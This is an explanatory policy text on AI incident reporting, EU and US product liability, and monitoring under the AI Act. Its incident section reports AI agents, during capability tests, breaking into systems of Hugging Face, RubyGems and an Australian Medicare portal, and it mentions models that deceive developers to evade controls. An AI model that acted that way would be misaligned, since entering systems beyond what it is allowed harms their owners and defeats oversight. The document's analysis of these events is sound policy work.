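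Review is also more accurate when it follows an objection, because somebody has a reason to suspect a mistake. If 40 rejected applicants object and 20 of them are right, half of the reviewed decisions are wrong, instead of 5%. The required catch rate under the formula is then only 3%, so even a mediocre reviewer would correct more errors than they create.

The law supports such objections in part. Deployers that use a high-risk system for a listed use to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. If such a decision significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role, except in critical infrastructure. This right applies only to listed uses, so it covers the job applicant but not the patient. Neither rule requires the employer to reconsider, so an applicant who wants that would have to rely on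 Article 22 of the privacy regulation or on national employment law. A successful objection can lead to a job only if the employer receives it before filling the post.

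## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

A successful objection corrects one bad decision, but a fault in the system will keep producing others until someone notices the pattern. Testing before release cannot rule out such faults, because a system's use, data and software all change afterwards. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start using the scan reader on younger patients, and the supplier of the model behind the ranking program may replace it with another version. A released system also handles far more cases than any test covers. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will occur about 100 times in a million.

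The AI Act divides responsibility for a system after its release among the developer, the deployer and a public authority. The developer carries out **post-market monitoring**, which means continually collecting and reviewing data on how its system performs for all its customers. The deployer monitors the system in its own workplace. The authority carries out **market surveillance**, which means inspecting products on the market and ordering companies to correct or remove unsafe ones.

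Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The exemption for older systems also applies to this duty.

### Following one fault

Suppose a hospital that uses the scan reader replaces its scanner on 1 March 2029. The developer did not train the scan reader on images from the new scanner, and the share of tumours it misses rises from 4% to 12%.

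The program's automatic logs show what it marked but not the correct diagnosis, so the hospital can detect the fault only by comparing them with the radiologists' reports. Suppose the radiologists find 25 tumours a month, and the average number the program leaves unmarked has risen from one to three. Three unmarked tumours in one month are weak evidence of a fault, because before the change the program would have missed at least that many by chance in about 8% of months. Six or more among 50 over two months would have happened only about 1.4% of the time, so a careful hospital could suspect a fault by the end of April.

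A hospital that does not make this comparison may learn of the fault only when a patient returns with a cancer that both the program and the radiologist missed. If radiologists miss 10% of tumours and their misses are independent of the program's, both now miss the same tumour about once every three months instead of once every nine. That is too rare for any one radiologist to notice a pattern.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse performance data actively throughout the system's life, according to a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. A good plan for the scan reader would name the hospitals that supply data, require them to report new scanners, and state what rise in misses triggers an investigation. The developer can also distinguish a real rise in misses from chance more easily than a single hospital can, because it can combine data from many hospitals.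 If ten hospitals of the same size install the new scanner, the program leaves about 30 of 250 tumours unmarked in the first month instead of 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. But under Article 72 deployers may provide data and do not have to, so the developer should secure access to the hospitals' findings in its contracts.

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions list the supported scanners and omit the new one, the hospital has broken this duty. If the new scanner is listed, the hospital must still stop using the program and inform the developer or distributor and the authority as soon as it has reason to think the program presents a risk, even if no patient has been harmed. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

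### Serious incidents

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

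The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) introduced a draft meant to clarify them. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, both of which apply to the scan reader. The compliance website Standard Intelligence explains that harm caused through a doctor's decision also counts, so an incident can meet the definition even if a radiologist signed the report.

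The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a normal deadline of 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits two weeks to tell the developer may leave the developer only one day to report. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

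The first report can be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so it should not rush out an update that overwrites the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The developer of the scan reader instead reports a missed tumour under medical device law, which has similar deadlines: generally 15 days, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

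The ranking program falls fully under Article 73, but its harm is harder to recognise as an incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that under the draft, breaches of fundamental rights count as serious incidents only if they are significant and large-scale. Rejecting one applicant in 140th place would not qualify, but unlawfully discriminating against hundreds of parents probably would. The firm can discover such discrimination only by comparing many applicants.

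A critique published by Tech Policy Press objects that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. Suppose the ranking program places an applicant slightly too low, and another company's program then uses that rank to decide who gets an interview. Both developers might find no serious incident in their own data, even if the two programs together exclude most parents.

### Correction, recall and fines

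Article 20 requires a developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if the developer has reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall removes systems that customers already have, which for software can mean switching them off remotely. The developer of the scan reader might block scans from the new machine, then release a retrained version, with a new conformity assessment if the change is substantial. Liability law also gives developers reasons to supply safety updates.

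Switching the program off everywhere could also harm patients. A hospital that employs fewer radiologists because it relies on the program cannot quickly hire more, so blocking the program's use with one scanner model may be safer than a full recall.

If an authority finds that the ranking program breaks the Act, it can order the developer to correct the program within at most 15 working days. If the developer fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the program in its country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The authority can also order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Medical device law gives authorities similar powers over the scan reader.

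The Act's fines for high-risk systems also apply to a developer that fails to correct a non-compliant system and to a deployer that fails to suspend a dangerous one. Article 73 is not among the breaches that carry these fines, so for a late incident report, an authority would have to rely on national penalties or argue that the developer's quality management system is defective.

### Deadlines for frontier developers

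In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several US states have since passed their own requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives California's deadlines, and *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* (FoxxeLabs) gives New York's. The AI Act says only that developers of the most capable models must report "without undue delay", but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) lists specific deadlines from the Commission's reporting template.

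| Rules | Urgent cases | Other reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death | 15 days |

The European template also calls for an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. California requires only a "short and plain" description.

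New York has the shortest general deadline, but it applies only to events the law covers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may need a long one just to find out whether an event meets these conditions.

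### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, during an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before going public.

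Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that the company had filed no formal incident report with the AI Office. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

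On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company informed the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, and found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the Australian government, so faster notice from the company would have solved only part of the problem.

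### Duties before a system reaches the market

These incidents exposed a gap in the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before release. As MLex (2026) explains, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An authority could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents entered another organisation's systems. The developer has the better argument on the wording, because the Act defines real-world testing as testing done to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape has no such purpose. By contrast, a firm that deliberately tests its ranking program on real applicants before selling it must report serious incidents.

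Even if a model is on the market, the definition of a serious incident is a poor fit for hacking. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, note that lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a specific use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only the part on serious harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, and property seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they do not bind the courts.

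Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless argue that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, during the incident. In their view, its involvement brought the incident under the Act, and a useful report then had to cover the unreleased model too. The argument fits the purpose of reporting, which is to tell regulators about dangers they cannot see. But a court may hesitate to fine a company under a definition that the Commission had to stretch. The argument would also fail if only an unreleased model had been involved.

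Under one of the Act's recitals, a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that an agent that enters a system containing personal data affects people's rights, so this exclusion would not apply. That argument would not cover an intrusion that exposed only a company's trade secrets.

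### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after these incidents happened. The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies that month (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but that threat has little force against a model that the company never released.

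In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily supplied were insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. The Commission has announced no fine or finding of a breach. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it.

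### Telling those affected

A report to a regulator may not reach the organisation whose systems an agent entered. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes OpenAI's proposal that developers promptly notify affected parties in writing if a model gets past their security controls without authorisation during development or evaluation. The duty would apply if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

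This would fill a gap, but the word "materially" lets the developer decide that an intrusion was too minor to report. In a case like the Australian one, a developer that found no sign of access to patient records might not report the intrusion. "Prompt" also needs to be defined as a number of days. Requiring notice of any confirmed intrusion would be simpler and would let the affected organisation judge the damage from its own records.

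The research institute LawAI proposes that California require developers to report near misses and events such as an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. Developers would also have to maintain procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years. Detection is essential because a reporting deadline that starts when an incident is discovered gives careless companies an advantage. OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring during development. One critic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect large companies from smaller competitors, although limiting the rule to frontier developers would reduce that problem.

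Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do for some reports. This could encourage companies to report more incidents, but full protection would also cover a developer that ignored obvious warnings. A narrower rule could reduce the fine for a prompt report without affecting victims' claims.

### What incident reports can show

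An authority learns of a harm only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI system and reports it. The expected number of known cases is therefore

harms × share noticed × share linked to the system × share reported

Suppose a faulty scan-reading program seriously harms 100 patients by missing their tumours. If 60% learn of the error, hospitals trace half of those cases to the program, and 80% of the traced cases reach the authority, the authority learns of 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 cases. Now suppose a ranking program unfairly excludes 1,000 applicants. If only 5% suspect unfair treatment, a fifth of those can link it to the program, and half of the linked cases reach the authority, the authority learns of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 cases. The ranking program harmed ten times as many people as the scan-reading program, but an authority relying on reports alone would think it harmed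 about a fifth as many.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If hospitals start comparing logs with diagnoses and trace every noticed case to the program, the number of known cases doubles to 48 with no additional harm. Wider use also produces more reports even if the program becomes safer, so authorities need to know how often hospitals use it to calculate a rate.

Reports are more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring how often failures happen. A single well-investigated report about the new scanner is enough for the authority to warn every hospital that has one. But the authority will have to test the ranking program with pairs of CVs to find out how often it treats parents unfairly, because most of the people it harms will never know they have anything to report.

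## Product liability in the European Union

Reporting an incident may protect future patients, but a patient whose tumour an AI program missed has to bring a claim to get compensation. In the European Union, the most promising claim is usually one for product liability against the developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, sets out the rules. A court has to decide whether the system is a product, whether it was defective, whether the directive covers the harm, whether the defect caused that harm, who must pay and whether any defence applies.

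Suppose the patient had the scan in April 2029, a month after the new scanner raised the program's miss rate from 4% to 12%, and learned of the cancer a year later.

### Software as a product

The scan reader counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's own computers or the hospital uses it online by subscription. BVMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies in Germany, interprets the German bill the same way.

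EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. The developer of a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine might therefore argue that information, not a product, caused the harm. A claimant could reply that the chatbot generated the advice by running, whereas a newspaper only prints what somebody wrote. The claimant probably has the better argument, because the directive covers software on the ground that it can cause damage "through its execution". This doubt does not arise for the scan reader, since the recitals mention innovative medical devices and AI systems among the products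 that claimants will struggle to understand.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If the developer of the scan reader builds a volunteer's free image library into its product, the developer, not the volunteer, is liable for faults in the library. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

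### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that people are entitled to expect or the safety that the law requires, so a developer that meets every requirement of the AI Act can still be held liable. The court considers what the public at large may expect, rather than what the injured person expected. It takes all the circumstances into account, including the instructions, the foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users, but warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, however many there are.

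The court must also consider how any ability to learn after release affects the product. A developer that designs a system capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Poor cybersecurity can be a defect too, and if hackers exploit it, the developer still owes the victim full compensation.

One missed tumour does not prove that a program is defective, because nobody can expect it to find every tumour. If the developer declared that the program finds 95 in 100 tumours, and it does, a patient whose tumour is among the other five will probably lose the case. The patient could argue that the program, like a smoke alarm, is made to prevent damage. Failing to prevent damage counts against such a product, but it is only one of many factors in deciding whether the product is defective.

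The patient's case is much stronger with the new scanner, because the program's miss rate of 12% is more than double the declared 5%. If the instructions did not list the scanner, the developer will say that the hospital misused the program. However, foreseeable use includes some misuse, and hospitals often replace scanners. The developer could also have made the program reject images from unrecognised scanners.

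A product is not defective merely because a better rival or a later update exists, so developers can improve their programs without admitting a fault. A recall is evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one. A court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a software version are identical, so if one patient proves that a version fails with a new scanner, others harmed by the same combination should find it much easier to win their cases.

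### The harm that counts

Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Illness that a late diagnosis made worse | Yes, including treatment costs and lost wages |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
| Equipment used only for work | No |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
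| Work files that the same agent deletes | No |
| Money that an AI agent sends to the wrong person | No |
| A job lost through discrimination | No |

The patient can recover lost wages because they result from an injury, but the applicant cannot because theirs result from a rejection. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The old €500 deductible for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Member states may also no longer cap a company's total liability.

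A company that sells an AI agent that shops and makes payments under its own brand is the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But the directive excludes purely financial loss, so a customer whose agent wastes their savings has no claim under it. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear the losses themselves.

### Who pays

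The patient can sue the developer of the scan reader and, if a defective component caused the problem, the maker of that component. The supplier of a general-purpose model built into a product can be liable as a component maker. If the developer is outside the Union, the importer and the developer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither in the Union, the patient can sue the company that stores and dispatches the product.

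A distributor is liable only if none of these parties can be identified in the Union and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that gives buyers the impression that it is the seller.

The hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using the program. It becomes a manufacturer if it wrote the program itself, or if it substantially modified another developer's program without that developer's consent and then put the result into service. When several companies are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves.

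### Defences and time limits

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to argue that a defect in a product probably arose after they put it on the market. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still supply updates has that control. If the developer retrains the scan reader and makes it worse, it cannot rely on the quality of the original version. The directive does not oblige companies to supply updates, but a developer that fails to supply a necessary update when it could have must pay for the resulting harm. It should not have to pay if it supplied the update and the hospital never installed it.

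A developer is also not liable if complying with the law made the product defective. The AI Act leaves most design choices to developers, so this defence will rarely help.

The defence of unknowable risks, often called the development risk defence, is more important. The developer must prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just its own knowledge, was not enough to discover the defect. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product was released "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control, and the two can lead to different results. If the new scanner was already on sale when the developer released the scan reader, a simple test would have revealed the fault, and the defence fails. If the scanner came out later, the developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault at release. The patient could answer that the developer still controlled the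 software when the fault became discoverable. A recital mentions only the period of control, which supports the patient.

The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes, because Article 13 rules out reductions for the acts of third parties. The patient's carelessness can reduce the amount, for example if they ignored a letter inviting them to a follow-up scan.

The patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and a company liable for it. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, even if it results from the system's own continuous learning, but ordinary updates do not. A substantially modified system counts as a new product, so a scan reader released in 2025 and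 substantially modified in 2029 should fall under the new directive.

### Court-ordered disclosure

The developer usually holds the evidence the patient needs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The patient might present the original scan, an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible, and the hospital's figures on missed tumours. The patient could then ask for the program's test results with different scanners, the logs for this scan, and complaints from other hospitals.

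The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so it would probably refuse a request for all the training data. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also make the developer compile new documents, such as a table of miss rates for each scanner, from existing information. The developer can also request evidence that the patient holds.

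In France, independent experts have usually gathered such evidence, according to the law firm CMS. The firm warns that manufacturers may now disclose huge quantities of documents to avoid a presumption against them, which may not help claimants. Courts can partly remedy this by ordering a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form.

A bigger weakness is that Article 9 applies only once a case is before a court. The patient must therefore sue before seeing the evidence and, in many member states, must pay at least some of the defendant's legal costs if the claim fails. The article also does not cover evidence held by third parties, so if the hospital is not a defendant, the patient needs national procedural law or data protection law to obtain its records.

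### The presumptions

The claimant must always prove the damage, but Article 10 replaces part of the proof of defect and causation with presumptions that the defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this damage | A defect |
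| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive connects to the AI Act by presuming a product defective when it breaches a **mandatory safety requirement** meant to prevent the harm suffered. If the scan reader's developer never checked that its data suited the scanners in use, the patient can point to the Act's rules on data. The program is also presumed defective if it cannot record events as the Act requires, so a developer gains nothing by leaving out the logs. A missing postal address on the packaging would not create the presumption, because the rule requiring one does not guard against missed tumours.

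This link will take time to come into effect. An AI scan reader released in 2027 falls under the new liability rules but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the patient would have to show a breach of medical device law instead.

A glass bottle that explodes during normal use is an example of an **obvious malfunction**. A program's failure to mark a tumour is much less obviously a malfunction, because even a good program misses some tumours.

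The presumption for **excessive difficulty** applies when technical or scientific complexity would make it too hard for the claimant to prove the case, even after evidence has been disclosed. The recitals give two examples: machine learning, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove it. Complexity alone is not enough, because the claimant must also show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer can contest both the difficulty and the likelihood. These limits address an objection developers may raise, that almost every AI case is complex and the exception will therefore become the rule.

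The directive does not define "likely". With the new scanner, the defective program misses 12 of every 100 tumours. Suppose a sound program would have missed 4 of those 12 and no others. The chance that it would have marked this patient's tumour is then 8/12, or 67%. If the radiologist would have acted on nine marks out of ten, the chance that the defect delayed the diagnosis is 0.67 × 0.9, or about 60%, which most people would call likely.

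The patient must also connect the delay to the harm. Extra surgery and a longer absence from work may be easy to attribute to a later diagnosis, but a death is harder to attribute. Suppose 30 of 100 such patients die if treated at once, and 50 die if treated a year later. The delay accounts for 20 of the 50 deaths, or 40%, so the family could not show that the delay was more likely than not the cause. The presumption of a causal link helps them, because such a death is typical of a defect in cancer detection. The developer would use the 40% figure to rebut the presumption. Whether that is enough depends on the national standard of proof, which the directive leaves in place. French courts can also award part of the damages for a lost chance of survival.

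### The rejected applicant

The applicant ranked 140th generally has no claim under the directive, because a recital excludes discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for liability by themselves. If the rejection caused medically diagnosed depression, the harm would fall within Article 6, but the applicant would still have to persuade a court that a ranking program is unsafe because its results can make people ill.

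Employment discrimination law is more promising. Better Regulation's *Article 10 Burden of proof* (2000) reproduces the EU rule for discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, under which the employer must prove there was no discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it. A 2006 directive contains a similar rule for sex discrimination. A mother whom the program marked down for a career gap could argue that this practice puts women at a disadvantage. A father would find this harder, because parenthood itself is not one of these grounds.

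The first facts are difficult to establish. In the earlier example of a bias audit, 48% of women and 52% of men scored above the median, a gap that might not persuade a court. The applicant also has no general right to see the employer's data. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant could not demand to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to provide any information could count against the employer.

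The General Data Protection Regulation may help applicants obtain both evidence and compensation. It gives people access to their data and, for certain automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. It also entitles them to compensation for financial and other damage if the employer broke the regulation's rules, for instance by unlawfully letting the program reject applicants without human involvement. Applicants can also bring a fault claim against the developer under national law, but some countries, including Germany, seldom compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

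### Which states are ready

The 27 member states must have national laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026, and at least four had adopted theirs by early December. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reported in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform since 1989. The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

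In September, eleven other states had drafts, with Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Austria has since consulted on a draft, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

If a country has missed the deadline for transposing the directive into national law, a patient there cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a patient who still suffers a loss because of the delay may be able to claim damages from the state.

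The directive forbids stricter or weaker national rules except where it allows them, but national laws are starting to differ. Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for unknowable risks, while most other national drafts keep the defence against such liability. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption for difficult cases, which would make the presumption easier to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this change.

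*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) describes several other national drafts. Denmark's draft lets courts order a party to create new documents, whereas Finland's limits such orders to how a party presents existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them. Denmark would also make distributors pay unless they can show that nobody in the supply chain was negligent. The Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised.

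Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to choose the most favourable court. The risk is smaller than it sounds because courts in most member states apply the law of the patient's home country, including its presumptions, if the product was also sold there. Disclosure follows the court's own procedure, so differences in disclosure rules give claimants a stronger reason to choose one court over another.

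### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the new product liability rules in September 2022 together with an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The two were meant to complement each other, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the product liability draft contained a placeholder for the AI Liability Directive.

The AI Liability Directive would have made claims under existing national fault law easier to prove, without creating a new duty to pay compensation. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit if the potential claimant had already asked for it without success. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

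Courts would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

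The rejected applicant could have used the first rule to find out whether the developer had tested for career gaps. If the developer had not, the second rule could have linked that omission to the low ranking. But the applicant would still have had to prove that a fair ranking would have led to a job, or that the low ranking had caused some other loss that national law compensates. The proposal left the member states to decide which losses to compensate.

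In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive.

### The 2026 debate

The incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems revived the idea. On 22 October 2026, during a debate in the European Parliament on a global framework for AI, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if one exploded at home. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

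From 9 December, AI developers face the same no-fault liability as the charger's manufacturer when their software injures someone, because the product liability directive treats software as a product. The weakest premise in the charger comparison is that they do not already face it. The withdrawn AI liability directive would not have made them liable without fault. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. If a model escapes during an internal test, its developer can argue that it never placed the model on the market. A company whose systems the model enters cannot claim under the product liability directive at all, because only natural persons can. That leaves both the people harmed by such an escape and the companies with national fault law, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

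Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position on autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German MEP from Kokalari's political group, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

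The weakest point in Kokalari's argument is the assumption that safety rules can replace liability rules. The AI Act can lead to a fine or a recall, but it gives a victim no right to damages. It also mostly exempts testing before release.

Opponents could argue more persuasively that the Union should first see how the new product liability rules work. The Commission must evaluate them by December 2030, and appeal court judgments will go into a public database. But those judgments will not show how discrimination victims or hacked companies fare under national fault law, so a narrow law on disclosure in such cases would not have to wait for them. It would also leave each country free to decide which losses deserve compensation.

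## Product liability in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's directive. People injured by an AI system sue mostly under state law, much of which judges have developed case by case. Unlike the EU's directive, no act of Congress settles whether software is a product, so judges face that question in individual lawsuits, most prominently over suicides that families blame on chatbots.

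### What a plaintiff can claim

In a **design defect** claim, the plaintiff argues that the company's design makes every copy of the product unsafe. In a **failure to warn** claim, the plaintiff argues that the company did not adequately tell users about a risk. Plaintiffs can usually bring both as strict liability claims. In a **negligence** claim, they must also prove that the company owed them a duty of care and was careless. Most states also recognise manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the intended design, but these seldom matter for software because its copies are identical.

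Plaintiffs often bring all these claims together in case a court rejects some of them. Negligence is a useful fallback because a defendant can be careless whether or not it sold a product.

A missing warning leads to liability only if a proper one would have prevented the injury. Under Florida law, for example, someone who never read the existing label cannot recover damages, because better wording would not have prevented the injury. For medical products, manufacturers generally have to warn the doctor, not the patient. If the developer of the scan reader did not disclose that it had not tested the program with a new scanner, the patient would have to show that the hospital or radiologist would have acted on that information.

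### Two tests for a defective design

Under the **consumer expectations** test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They can argue that nobody expects a homework aid to encourage self-harm. The test works less well for the scan reader, since ordinary patients do not know how many tumours it should find.

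Under the **risk-utility** test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. California lets plaintiffs use either this test or the consumer expectations test, but it reserves the latter for products that ordinary users understand well enough to judge. Under California's risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design.

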